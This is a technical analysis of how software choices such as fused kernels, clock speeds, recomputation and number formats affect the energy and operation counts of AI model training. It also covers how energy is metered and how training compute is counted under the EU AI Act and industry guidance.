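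Pan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in three newer inference programs with the same workload and scheduling, and the least efficient used up to 2.97 times as much energy as the most efficient. For a single operator, a convolution used in image processing, one framework used up to 3.35 times as much energy as another. All of these systems can be run from Python. The differences came from the kernels they selected, their settings and unnecessary work such as copying data.

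These comparisons cover inference programs and single operators, so they do not establish that there would be a threefold gap between two well-tuned training programs. They do show that the GPU and the model alone do not determine energy use.

### Software choices that change the arithmetic or the time

A software choice can affect energy by changing the number of operations the GPU executes, the time they take or the power the GPU draws. The mathematical operation count includes only the operations the model's equations require, but a GPU may execute more, for example when it repeats a calculation to save memory.

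Attention is the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. A simple program calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes all the scores to the GPU's main memory and reads them back for the next step. FlashAttention, a widely used replacement, fuses these steps into one kernel and handles the scores in small blocks that fit in fast on-chip memory. It recalculates some intermediate values instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic but finishes sooner. Kurzynski and colleagues cite a 7.6-fold speed-up for attention. They also cite estimates that attention can take over 40 per cent of a model's running time. At 40 per cent, that speed-up would shorten the whole run by about 35 per cent. The energy saving would also depend on how power draw changed.

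**Compilation.** A compiler for neural networks can merge several small operations into one kernel, which reduces memory traffic and the number of instructions the CPU sends. The gain depends on how much time the original program wasted, so it is far smaller for a large language model that already keeps its GPUs busy. The jump from 14 to 93 per cent utilisation in *FlashMoE* came from kernels merged by hand, not by a compiler.

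Merging operations does not always save energy. Pan and colleagues tested a PyTorch function that combines a matrix multiplication with an addition. On large matrices, it selected a kernel that read more data from memory and used 10 per cent more energy than separate functions for the two operations did, although both versions took the same time.

**Number format.** Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces memory traffic and lets the GPU do more operations per second. Tao and colleagues use an 8-bit format for much of the forward and backward passes and a 16-bit format for steps that need more precision. The number of mathematical operations stays the same, but rounding changes the results slightly.

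In an older example, PyTorch stopped using TF32, a reduced-precision format, by default for matrix multiplication. The image generator Stable Diffusion did not switch it back on, and its energy use per task rose by 12.5 per cent, according to Pan and colleagues. How a law should count operations in different formats is a separate question.

**Recomputation and padding.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. A program can delete them and recalculate them later. In a controlled test by Tao and colleagues, doing this for every block of the model freed nearly two thirds of the memory activations had used but reduced throughput by about a fifth. The run would therefore take about 25 per cent longer and, if power stayed the same, use about 25 per cent more energy. The forward pass accounts for roughly a third of the arithmetic in training, so repeating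 all of it increases the number of operations executed by up to a third.

Padding also adds operations. A mixture-of-experts program can reserve the same number of places for every expert and multiply the empty places along with the full ones. Tao and colleagues tested this method with 25 per cent spare capacity. On the largest batch, it took 29 per cent longer than a method that skipped the empty places. On small batches, it was faster, despite the extra arithmetic, because the GPU handles regular shapes more efficiently.

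### Clock speed and power limits

A GPU's clock speed sets how many steps it takes per second. The part of its power that comes from switching transistors is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, as *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If a calculation takes a time proportional to 1/f, the switching energy is proportional to

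V²f × (1/f) = V².

A slower clock therefore saves switching energy only because it allows a lower voltage. The GPU also draws some power regardless of clock speed, and this takes more energy over a longer run. Below a certain clock speed, the extra energy outweighs the saving.

Braga and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on four A100s at several clock speeds, with the same arithmetic each time. Lowering the clock from 1,410 to 1,170 megahertz cut GPU energy by 22 per cent and lengthened training by 18 per cent, so average power fell by about a third. A smaller reduction, to 1,290 megahertz, cut energy by 9 per cent and lengthened training by 5 per cent.

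They also built a program that slows the GPU only when something else is holding up the work. Across twelve models, it cut energy use by 17 per cent on average and slowed training by 4 per cent. The average includes image models with long data-loading delays, so it probably overstates the saving for a large language model.

GPUs can also slow down without any instruction from the developer. *FinGraV* (2024) describes how heavy matrix multiplication caused a GPU's built-in power management to reduce the clock speed. In Kurzynski and colleagues' tests, lost clock speed was the largest single reason training fell short of the hardware's theoretical performance. It reduced performance more than the gaps between kernels, the delay most closely tied to Python.

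### Waiting between GPUs

Developers often divide a large model into stages, each on its own group of GPUs, and pass small batches from one stage to the next. The stages rarely take exactly the same time because each stage consists of whole layers. GPUs with shorter stages finish early and draw power while they wait.

*Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (Chung, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes Perseus, a program designed to reduce this waste. Perseus measures the time and energy of each stage at different clock speeds. It then slows the GPUs that would otherwise finish early so that they finish just when the others need their results. The run takes almost the same time but uses less energy.

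On A100s with four stages, Perseus saved 3.2 to 13.2 per cent of GPU energy and slowed training by at most 2.3 per cent. On the cheaper A40s with eight stages, it saved 15.7 to 28.5 per cent with almost no slowdown. A developer could not add these savings to those from a lower clock speed, because the two overlap. Running every calculation at its most energy-efficient speed, regardless of the delay, would have saved an average of 16 per cent on the A100s and 27 per cent on the A40s.

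Training runs usually contain several copies of the whole sequence of stages, and all of them must synchronise after each step. If overheating or a slow disk delays one copy, the others have to wait, so Perseus can slow them as well to save energy. Chung and colleagues had no cluster large enough to train a model with 175 billion parameters, so they emulated the training using measurements of individual layers. They estimated energy savings of up to 30 per cent when one copy was slow.

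Uneven data can cause a similar loss. Pan and colleagues trained a small model on two GPUs, one with a third more batches to process than the other. A standard PyTorch feature kept the GPU that finished first busy with messages full of zeros until the other was done. Letting that GPU idle instead reduced total energy by about 23 per cent, with the same training time and accuracy.

Slowing part of a training run to save energy can also waste it. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its own answers, some GPUs may generate text while others wait to train on it. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* warns that lowering the GPUs' clock speed in one phase can keep the waiting GPUs drawing power for longer.

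### The effect of the data

Two matrix multiplications of the same size need the same number of operations but can draw different amounts of power. A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, and the numbers in the matrices affect how often that happens. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, repeated one matrix multiplication on an A100 with different values. Power varied by up to 67 per cent, depending on the values, their positions and how many were distinct. Tao and colleagues cite another result in which power varied by nearly 40 per cent.

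If the GPU is already at its power limit, processing values that need more power can make it lower its clock speed. The data then affects the running time instead of the power. Tao and colleagues therefore used the same distribution of values when comparing methods.

The 67 per cent figure comes from a test that used double precision, a 64-bit format that developers rarely use to train language models, and matrices that the researchers designed to differ. Two ordinary training runs would probably differ much less. But a short benchmark with artificial numbers may poorly estimate the energy a real run will use, even if both use the same software.

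### The choices compared

The effects in the table come from different models and hardware, and several of them overlap, so they cannot be multiplied into a total.

| Choice | Measured effect | Effect on operations |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing Python | Saves at most the time GPUs spend waiting for it | None |
| Fused attention | Attention up to 7.6 times as fast | Mathematical count unchanged; the GPU executes somewhat more |
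| Merging kernels | From 10% more energy in one case to utilisation rising from 14% to 93% in another | Mathematical count unchanged |
| Number format | 12.5% more energy with TF32 switched off | Mathematical count unchanged |
| Full recomputation | About 25% more time | Mathematical count unchanged; the GPU executes up to a third more |
| Padding for experts | From faster to 29% slower | Mathematical count unchanged; the GPU executes 25% more in the padded layers |
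| Lower clock speed | 9–22% less energy for 5–18% more time | None |
| Less waste between GPUs | 3–28.5% less energy, with little or no slowdown | Mathematical count unchanged |
| Different data values | Up to 67% variation in power | None |

None of these studies measured energy in a frontier training run. Perseus ran on real GPUs only with models of a few billion parameters, and its results for larger models are emulated. Braga and colleagues used four GPUs for their clock-speed measurements with Llama 3 8B, and Pan and colleagues tested servers with at most eight GPUs.

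Tao and colleagues came closest in scale, with a model of 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs, but the result they report for it is a speed of 858 trillion useful operations per second per GPU. At that rate, the cluster would need almost nine months to reach 10^25 operations.

The percentages could be larger or smaller in a frontier run. Chung and colleagues were able to divide the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 into much more even stages than the 3-billion-parameter version, which left less waste to remove. But a larger cluster is more likely to contain a slow GPU that keeps the rest waiting.

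## What does a reported energy figure include, and how accurate is it?

The energy figure for a training run can nearly double if the developer counts the whole data centre instead of only the chips, even with the same software. Sensors add errors, and a popular measuring tool consistently underestimates energy use. The AI Act's documentation duty does not settle which equipment a figure should cover.

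### What each meter covers

The energy boundary of a figure is the set of equipment whose energy use it includes. Developers can measure energy at four points between the processor and the electricity grid.

| Reading | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor counter (RAPL) | The CPU and, on many machines, its memory | GPUs, fans, storage, losses in the power supply |
| GPU board sensor | The GPU and its memory | The CPU and the rest of the server |
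| Server power meter | Everything that runs from the server's plug | Separate network switches and storage, cooling of the building |
| Facility meter | All computing equipment, plus cooling, lighting and power distribution | Energy used to make the hardware |

Most of the language rankings rely on RAPL, which on its own captures little of the energy used in AI training because GPUs do most of the computation. Programs can also misread RAPL's counter, and van Kempen and colleagues found this error in an earlier measuring tool.

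Most modern Nvidia boards measure power with a shunt resistor, which has a small, known resistance. The voltage across it shows the current, and current multiplied by the supply voltage gives power. Some older and cheaper boards instead estimate power from the activity of the chip's circuits. Users usually read the result through nvidia-smi, a program that comes with the graphics driver.

A facility meter covers cooling, but it also covers every other job in the building. To estimate one run's share, an operator can multiply the energy its servers used by the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE):

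PUE = total facility energy / energy used by computing equipment.

At a PUE of 1.2, the facility uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment. The lowest possible value is 1.0. The ratio does not show how efficiently the equipment computes. For example, fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so inefficient fans can lower the PUE. Operators often quote an annual average, which may be too low for a run in a hot summer and too high for one in winter.

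### How accurate are GPU sensors?

The most detailed test of Nvidia's power sensors found larger errors than the company's documentation states. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) examined more than 70 GPUs from twelve generations of chip design. For GPUs they could install in their own test computer, they placed a separate meter between the power supply and the GPU that took 5,000 readings a second. They ran a program that switched the GPU between high and low power at set intervals, and compared the meter's readings with the sensor's.

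Nvidia's documentation gives the accuracy of its GPU power sensors as plus or minus 5 watts. Yang and colleagues found an error of plus or minus 5 per cent, which is 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700 watts. They reviewed seven earlier studies that relied on these sensors. Five gave no details of their measuring method, and the other two assumed that nvidia-smi sampled power evenly over time.

On the A100 and H100, two GPUs widely used for AI training, the sensor samples power for only 25 per cent of the running time. Power can change sharply during the other 75 per cent without affecting the reading. In one test, an A100 ran the same kernel four times in 325 milliseconds, and nvidia-smi reported values from 80 to 200 watts.

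Nvidia added an option for instantaneous power readings in 2023, but its GPUs still provide new values only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). Many kernels finish in far less than a tenth of a second, so to measure a single kernel, researchers have to repeat or extend it until it runs several orders of magnitude longer.

The gaps in sampling matter less in a training run that lasts for weeks, as long as the samples fall at different points in the training step. The reading can still be wrong if the work repeats in time with the sensor. Suppose a GPU repeatedly draws 700 watts for 75 milliseconds and then 300 watts for 25. Its true average is 600 watts, but a sensor that samples 25 milliseconds out of every 100 could report 700 watts or 300, depending on when it starts. Yang and colleagues developed measuring practices for such problems, which reduced the error in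 their energy measurements by 35 per cent on average and 65 per cent in the best case.

### Random error and bias

Random errors tend to cancel out over many readings, while bias pushes them all in the same direction. If N boards have independent errors of typical size s, the error in their average is about

s / √N.

With s at 5 per cent and 10,000 boards, the result is 0.05 per cent. Errors in Nvidia's sensors would almost cancel out across a large cluster if each board read too high or too low independently of the others. A calibration fault shared by all the boards would not shrink at all.

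Leaving equipment out of the measurement also biases the energy figure. A GPU sensor doesn't measure the server's fans, for example, so averaging more GPU readings cannot correct for the energy the fans used.

### Software tools against a wall meter

Researchers often report the energy use of AI programs with CodeCarbon, a free Python library. It reads the processor counter and the GPU sensor at short intervals, multiplies each power reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results. The ML Emissions Calculator, another widely used tool, multiplies the running time by a fixed power, usually the processor's rated maximum, so it needs no sensor.

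Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared both methods with a plug-in energy meter. A computer with an Intel processor and one Nvidia RTX 4090 ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each test, and a program read the digits. Fischer averaged the results over three runs.

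Both methods produced errors of up to 40 per cent. CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models fairly well but always underestimated energy use, because it missed parts such as the power supply, cooling and other devices. The fixed-power method, which assumed 300 watts, overestimated energy use for small models and underestimated it for large ones. The computer drew up to 534 watts with the most demanding language model.

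Fischer found little variation between repeated runs for nearly all the models, so most of the error was bias. A user could correct CodeCarbon's total with a multiplier, but the right multiplier would depend on the computer and the workload. The absolute error tended to grow with model size, and it was larger when the image classifiers ran on the CPU than on the GPU.

Fischer tested finished models on a single workstation, so the percentages may not apply to training on a cluster, where data-centre servers have more GPUs per CPU and different fans and power supplies. CodeCarbon should still underestimate energy use there, because it would also miss those fans and power supplies.

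*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI systems for software developers, used CodeCarbon to add up the energy used by the CPU, GPU and memory, with a setting that estimates the power of one program instead of the whole machine. Two studies can therefore use CodeCarbon on the same computer and still differ in whether their totals cover one program or the whole machine.

### One run, three totals

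Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, and each GPU draws 700 watts on average. The GPU sensors would record

1,000 × 0.7 kW × 720 hours = 504,000 kilowatt-hours,

or 504 megawatt-hours (MWh).

Fischer's results suggest a range for the server's total energy use. If the sensors capture 80 per cent of it, the total is 504 / 0.8 = 630 MWh. If they capture only 60 per cent, which matches the largest errors in the study, the total is 840 MWh. For the building, Fischer cites research in which cooling used over 10 per cent of the total power. If cooling used exactly 10 per cent and there were no other overheads, the PUE would be 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11.

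| Boundary | Sensors capture 80% of server energy | Sensors capture 60% |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boards | 504 MWh | 504 MWh |
| Servers | 630 MWh | 840 MWh |
| Facility | 700 MWh | 933 MWh |

The facility total is 39 per cent higher than the GPU total in the first case and 85 per cent higher in the second. With a PUE of 1.5, the facility total in the second case would be 1,260 MWh, two and a half times the GPU total.

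Nvidia's specifications suggest that the 60 per cent case is plausible for data-centre hardware. The company rates its DGX H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The eight GPUs, at 700 watts each, account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, or 55 per cent. However, servers do not always run at their maximum, and the proportion changes with the workload.

These differences are larger than most software savings that researchers have measured in training. Suppose the developer in the first case cuts the GPUs' energy use by 20 per cent, or about 101 MWh, and the rest of the server uses as much as before. The facility total falls from 700 to about 588 MWh. If the developer reported only GPU energy before the change and facility energy after it, the published figure would rise from 504 to about 588 MWh.

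### What the AI Act requires

Annex XI of the AI Act requires documentation of the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", as reproduced by Springlex, a website that publishes EU legislation. Where the consumption is unknown, the figure "may be based on information about computational resources used". The annex does not specify which energy use the figure should include.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show compliance, includes a standard *Model Documentation Form*. Providers use it to report training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and to describe their method in about 100 words. The form does not specify whether the figure should cover the chips, the servers or the facility. In the example above, that choice alone changed the total by 39 to 85 per cent, far more than rounding does.

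A provider can enter "N/A" if it cannot make an estimate because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information, but it should state what kind of information is missing. The European Commission says in its 2026 answers to common questions that its AI Office will then make its own estimate from what it knows about the computing resources. The Office plans to use scientific literature, early results from a Commission study on energy-efficient AI and advice from its scientific panel.

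Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about the exemption to the European Ombudsman, which investigates poor administration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption breaks the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

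The inquiry opened in February 2026. When Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed it, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

### When the energy figure comes from compute

An energy figure that a provider has worked out from its operation count cannot serve as a check on that count. The provider multiplies the count, C, by an assumed energy per operation, k:

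E = k × C.

If the provider undercounts its operations by 20 per cent, the energy figure will also be 20 per cent too low. A regulator who divides energy by operations will get k, the energy per operation that the provider assumed, whether or not the count is right. An estimate by the AI Office would have the same weakness if the Office started from the provider's count.

"Computational resources" can also mean the number of chips and how long they ran. A provider could calculate the number of operations from the model's size and data, and the energy from the time its GPUs were in use. A large mismatch between the two might reveal a mistake. But if the provider estimated operations from the hardware instead, both figures would be based on the same chips and running time, so only a meter reading of the energy would add new information about the run.

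Providers also use the Code's form to tell the AI Office how many days of GPU time they used, which allows another rough check on the energy figure. One sample entry on the form is 2 × 10^5 days on Nvidia H100s. At 700 watts each, GPUs running for that long would use 3,360 MWh. But providers need to give only one significant figure, so the actual number could be anywhere from 150,000 to 250,000 days, or 2,520 to 4,200 MWh, excluding energy used by the rest of the servers and the building. The check could therefore catch an error of a factor of ten but not one of 20 per cent.

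### The delayed measuring method

The difficulty of measuring AI's energy use influenced the Act from the start. Irina Orssich, a Commission official, said in 2024 that energy use had come up in the negotiations but had been "hardly possible to measure", Euronews reported. The negotiators left the measurement method to a later delegated act.

The Commission gave this work low priority for 2026, but that did not necessarily rule out adopting a method that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

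From April to mid-May, the Commission consulted AI developers for a study on energy consumption, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers training and the use of finished models and that the responses will contribute to a measurement framework. The Commission also wants to design an energy label for AI models, but the Act gives it no legal basis for one, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

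Technical standards are also late. The Commission has asked for standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but nobody has yet delivered them, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The detailed documentation requirements therefore remain undefined.

Until a common method exists, one provider can report GPU energy and another can report facility energy, and both can comply by describing their methods. The AI Office could convert the figures to a common boundary only if the descriptions included each server's overhead and each facility's PUE.

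### What developers publish

Providers do not have to publish the figures they document for the AI Act. They must give the figures to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of open-source models may be exempt even from this requirement, unless the model presents systemic risk.

Some developers voluntarily publish energy information in model cards, the documents that describe a model and its uses. Meta's 2024 card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and a peak power of 700 watts per GPU for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. Multiplying the two figures gives about 21,600 MWh. This is a fixed-power estimate of the kind Fischer tested, and it uses the chip's rated maximum power instead of a meter reading. Meta says in the card that it adjusted the power for the efficiency of its data centres, but the listed 700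 watts doesn't include that adjustment, so the total covers only the GPUs.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a public energy rating for finished models. It measures GPU energy in watt-hours and awards up to five stars. It tests the models on the same hardware and tasks, which makes them easier to compare, but the figures leave out energy used by the rest of the server and the building. The rating also doesn't cover training, whose energy use Hugging Face considers well understood in principle but hard to verify, because outsiders have to trust the developer's data.

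Facility records could provide an outside check on a reported energy figure, but the public cannot see them for individual data centres in the EU. In September 2026 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint about this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). Even with those records, a researcher would need to know how much of the building's electricity went to the training run.

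## How is training compute counted, and which software choices change the count?

An architecture-based estimate of training compute depends only on the model and its data, so the programming language, libraries and chips cannot change it. A hardware-based estimate is only as accurate as the developer's figure for the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful arithmetic. Software can add a third or more to the operations a chip executes, but EU guidance lets providers leave out the largest addition, which is calculations repeated to save memory.

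### Counting from the model and the data

The architecture-based estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6PD,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used it to study how models improve with size. The 6 comes from the two passes:

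1. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2P operations.
2. The backward pass needs two calculations for each parameter. One finds how the error depends on the values that entered the layer, so that the computer can continue with the layer before it. The other finds how the error depends on the parameter itself. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which adds 4P.
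3. The two passes therefore take about 6P operations per token, or 6PD for all D tokens.

A developer who keeps some parameters fixed can skip the last calculation for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), counts 4 operations instead of 6 for each fixed parameter.

The formula omits the parameter update because it happens only once per batch of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of about 524,000 tokens, so the two passes took around 3 million operations per parameter for every update. The update itself takes a few dozen operations per parameter at most.

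The token count D includes repeated tokens. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the estimate is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting each token once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

The formula does not depend on the programming language, the program's speed or the type of chip. Slow and fast code that train the same model on the same data have the same P and D, just as the C++ and NumPy programs in the matrix test had the same nominal operation count.

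### What the short formula leaves out

Attention takes extra arithmetic that 6PD does not include, and the amount grows with the context, the stretch of text the model processes at once. In Kaplan and colleagues' derivation, the extra work as a fraction of 6PD is

n / 12d,

where n is the length of the context in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so attention added 1.4 per cent. With the same width and a context of 131,072 tokens, it would add 89 per cent.

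The Commission limits the short formula, 6PD, to "some dense large language models", where "dense" means every parameter is active for every token. But its definition of "large" seems to contain a mistake. The Commission compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the context length, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compare the model's width with that figure. The GPT-3 design with a 131,072-token context would pass the Commission's test by a factor of about 16 million, even though 6PD would miss nearly half the operations. A provider would do better to use the guidelines' general formula for such a model, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each full pass.

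Developers do most of their training on shorter texts. Llama 3.1 405B processed about 95 per cent of its training text in pieces of roughly 8,000 tokens and the rest in pieces of 131,000. Erben and colleagues compare the short formula's result with a detailed count that includes the long texts. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25.

The gap is larger for small models, because they are narrow relative to their context. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software written by AI, counted each type of operation separately for models with a context of 4,096 tokens. The core attention calculation accounted for 18.8 per cent of operations in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 26.5 per cent in one with 130 million. Models this small would need thousands of trillions of tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so leaving out this calculation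 matters mainly near the lower EU threshold of 10^23.

Detailed counts can also differ from one another. The standard formula for attention in studies of GPU efficiency gives twice as many operations as Kaplan and colleagues' version. In a language model, a token relates only to the tokens before it, so about half of all possible pairs are unnecessary. Some attention programs skip those pairs, while others calculate them and discard the results, so either convention is defensible. The choice changes the total for GPT-3 by 1.4 per cent, but the difference could be large for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

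P can also be counted in two ways. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, while the Chinchilla study of 2022 included them. A model with 600 million parameters, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has about 156 million parameters in its embedding table. If it is trained on 36 trillion tokens, 6PD gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP when P includes the table and 9.6 × 10^22 when it does not. Only the first figure exceeds the lower EU threshold, and it is the one that applies, because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the table usually makes up less than 1 per cent of the total.

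### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate is

C = N · L · H · U,

where

- N is the number of GPUs or other chips;
- L is the time they ran, in seconds;
- H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP/s;
- U is the average utilisation, the fraction of the peak speed the chips achieved.

If a developer uses several types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. This method also works for models that have no simple formula, such as image generators, because it does not require a description of the network.

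N and L come from the developer's records and H from the manufacturer's data sheet. U is the hardest to determine, and the Commission assumes 50 per cent in its own examples. One example is an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and 50 per cent utilisation, that is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the lower EU threshold. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from the research group Epoch AI, suggests 40 per cent for models other than large language models. At 40 per cent, the same image generator used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold.

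Using an assumed value of U also makes the count depend on the software's efficiency. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same chips. One finishes in 40 days at 50 per cent utilisation, and the other has slower software and needs 50 days at 40 per cent. The product of time and utilisation is the same, so the correct totals are equal. If both assume 45 per cent, the first developer's estimate is 10 per cent too low and the second's is 12.5 per cent too high. The slower program then appears to have used 25 per cent more compute.

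### What utilisation has to mean

The right value for U is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed spent on operations the model mathematically needs. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, define it as

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak speed.

For a cluster, the peak speed is N × H. Putting this MFU into the hardware formula gives

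C = L × tokens per second × operations per token = D × operations per token,

because the running time multiplied by the tokens per second is D. The number and speed of the chips have cancelled out. If the developer used 6P for the operations per token, the result is 6PD.

A developer who has measured MFU has therefore already made an architecture-based estimate. If the developer uses that MFU as U, agreement between the two methods shows only that the multiplication was correct. The hardware method gives an independent estimate when U comes from another source, such as the utilisation of similar runs, but that is when U is least certain. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills gaps in its database of AI models, large distributed runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent utilisation.

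The Commission's guidelines call U "GPU utilisation". The nvidia-smi counter of the same name records the share of time a GPU was executing any kernel, rather than how much work it did. Enskat and Wiesner compared this counter with MFU in almost 3,000 training runs on single GPUs. With 128 sequences in a batch, average MFU was between 28 and 44 per cent, depending on the GPU, while the counter read close to 90 per cent on the Nvidia models. With one sequence at a time, MFU was only about 1 per cent, but the counter read 40 to 55 per cent. On an AMD GPU, the counter read 100 per cent in every test.

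Take 10,000 Nvidia H100s that run for 30 days. The Commission gives their peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an MFU of 35 per cent, the calculation is

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using a counter reading of 90 per cent instead of MFU gives an estimate of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This mistake multiplies the estimate by 2.6 and moves it above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

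A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. H and U must refer to the same peak speed, or their product won't equal the speed the chip achieved and the compute count will be wrong.

Suppose 5,000 H100s train a model for 50 days, mostly in an 8-bit format, and the developer's software reports an MFU of 40 per cent. If the software measured this against the 16-bit peak, the total is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could easily make the mistake of multiplying by the 8-bit peak instead, because the run used that format, and get 1.7 × 10^25. The tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, calculates MFU against the 16-bit peak whatever format the run used.

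An estimate can also be wrong because it uses the wrong peak speed from a chip's data sheet. For some chips, Nvidia lists a higher speed that applies only if half the parameters are zero in a set pattern. Peak speed also depends on the number format. Nvidia's L4 has a peak of 121 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats but only about 30 trillion in 32-bit ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a medical language model whose developers reported the GPU model and the training time, but not the number format or whether they used the GPU's specialised matrix circuits. This left a fourfold uncertainty in the estimate.

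Two programs can also calculate MFU over different periods. For Google's TPU chips, the tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the operations by the time the chip spent on the steps that contain them, excluding waiting time. Multiplying the resulting MFU by the length of the whole run would overestimate the total. U must be averaged over all of L, including pauses and restarts.

### The counting rules

The Commission lets providers estimate cumulative training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because the total is hard to estimate, especially before a run is complete.

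The leading AI developers make their own recommendations through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. The principles in its *Measuring Training Compute* mostly match the Commission's, but the two tolerances serve different purposes.

| Question | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Which method? | Any, including the two formulas above | Either; counting from the architecture is more precise and often preferable |
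| Do number formats matter? | No, all floating-point operations count equally | No, and integer operations count as well |
| Does recomputation count? | Providers need not include it | Developers should not include it |
| How much inaccuracy is acceptable? | An overall error of up to 30% of the reported estimate | Simplifications that together change the total by less than 5% |

The Forum's 5 per cent allowance covers small calculations that a developer knowingly leaves out, such as embeddings, normalisation steps or the part of a mixture-of-experts model that assigns tokens to experts. It does not cover a poor estimate of U. Even for Llama 3.1 405B, 6PD differs from the detailed count by about 6 per cent, which slightly exceeds this allowance. The Commission's 30 per cent allowance covers all sources of error together, and the same difference takes up only about a fifth of it.

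Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, removes one way for software to change the count. The Forum justifies this rule by arguing that the number of operations is the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues agree, and add that a model trained in a 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Unlike the Forum, Erben and colleagues think the hardware-based method suits a regulator better because it is simple, works with any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. The Forum and Epoch AI consider counting from the architecture more exact. The disagreement is partly about what information a regulator can obtain. A developer can disclose the number of chips and days without disclosing P or D, but it cannot calculate its MFU without knowing how many operations its model needs per token.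 The regulator would have to trust the developer's MFU figure or assume one.

### Repeated operations

Whether recomputation counts can decide which side of the line a model is on. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the EU threshold. Now suppose the training software uses full recomputation to save memory. Repeating the forward pass adds another 2PD, or 3 × 10^24 operations. The chips execute 8PD in total, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The trained model is the same in both cases, apart from possible rounding differences.

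Recomputation adds a third to the 9 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25. That is just outside the Commission's 30 per cent margin for error, which extends to 1.17 × 10^25. But the guidelines don't require providers to count recomputation, so this provider can report 9 × 10^24.

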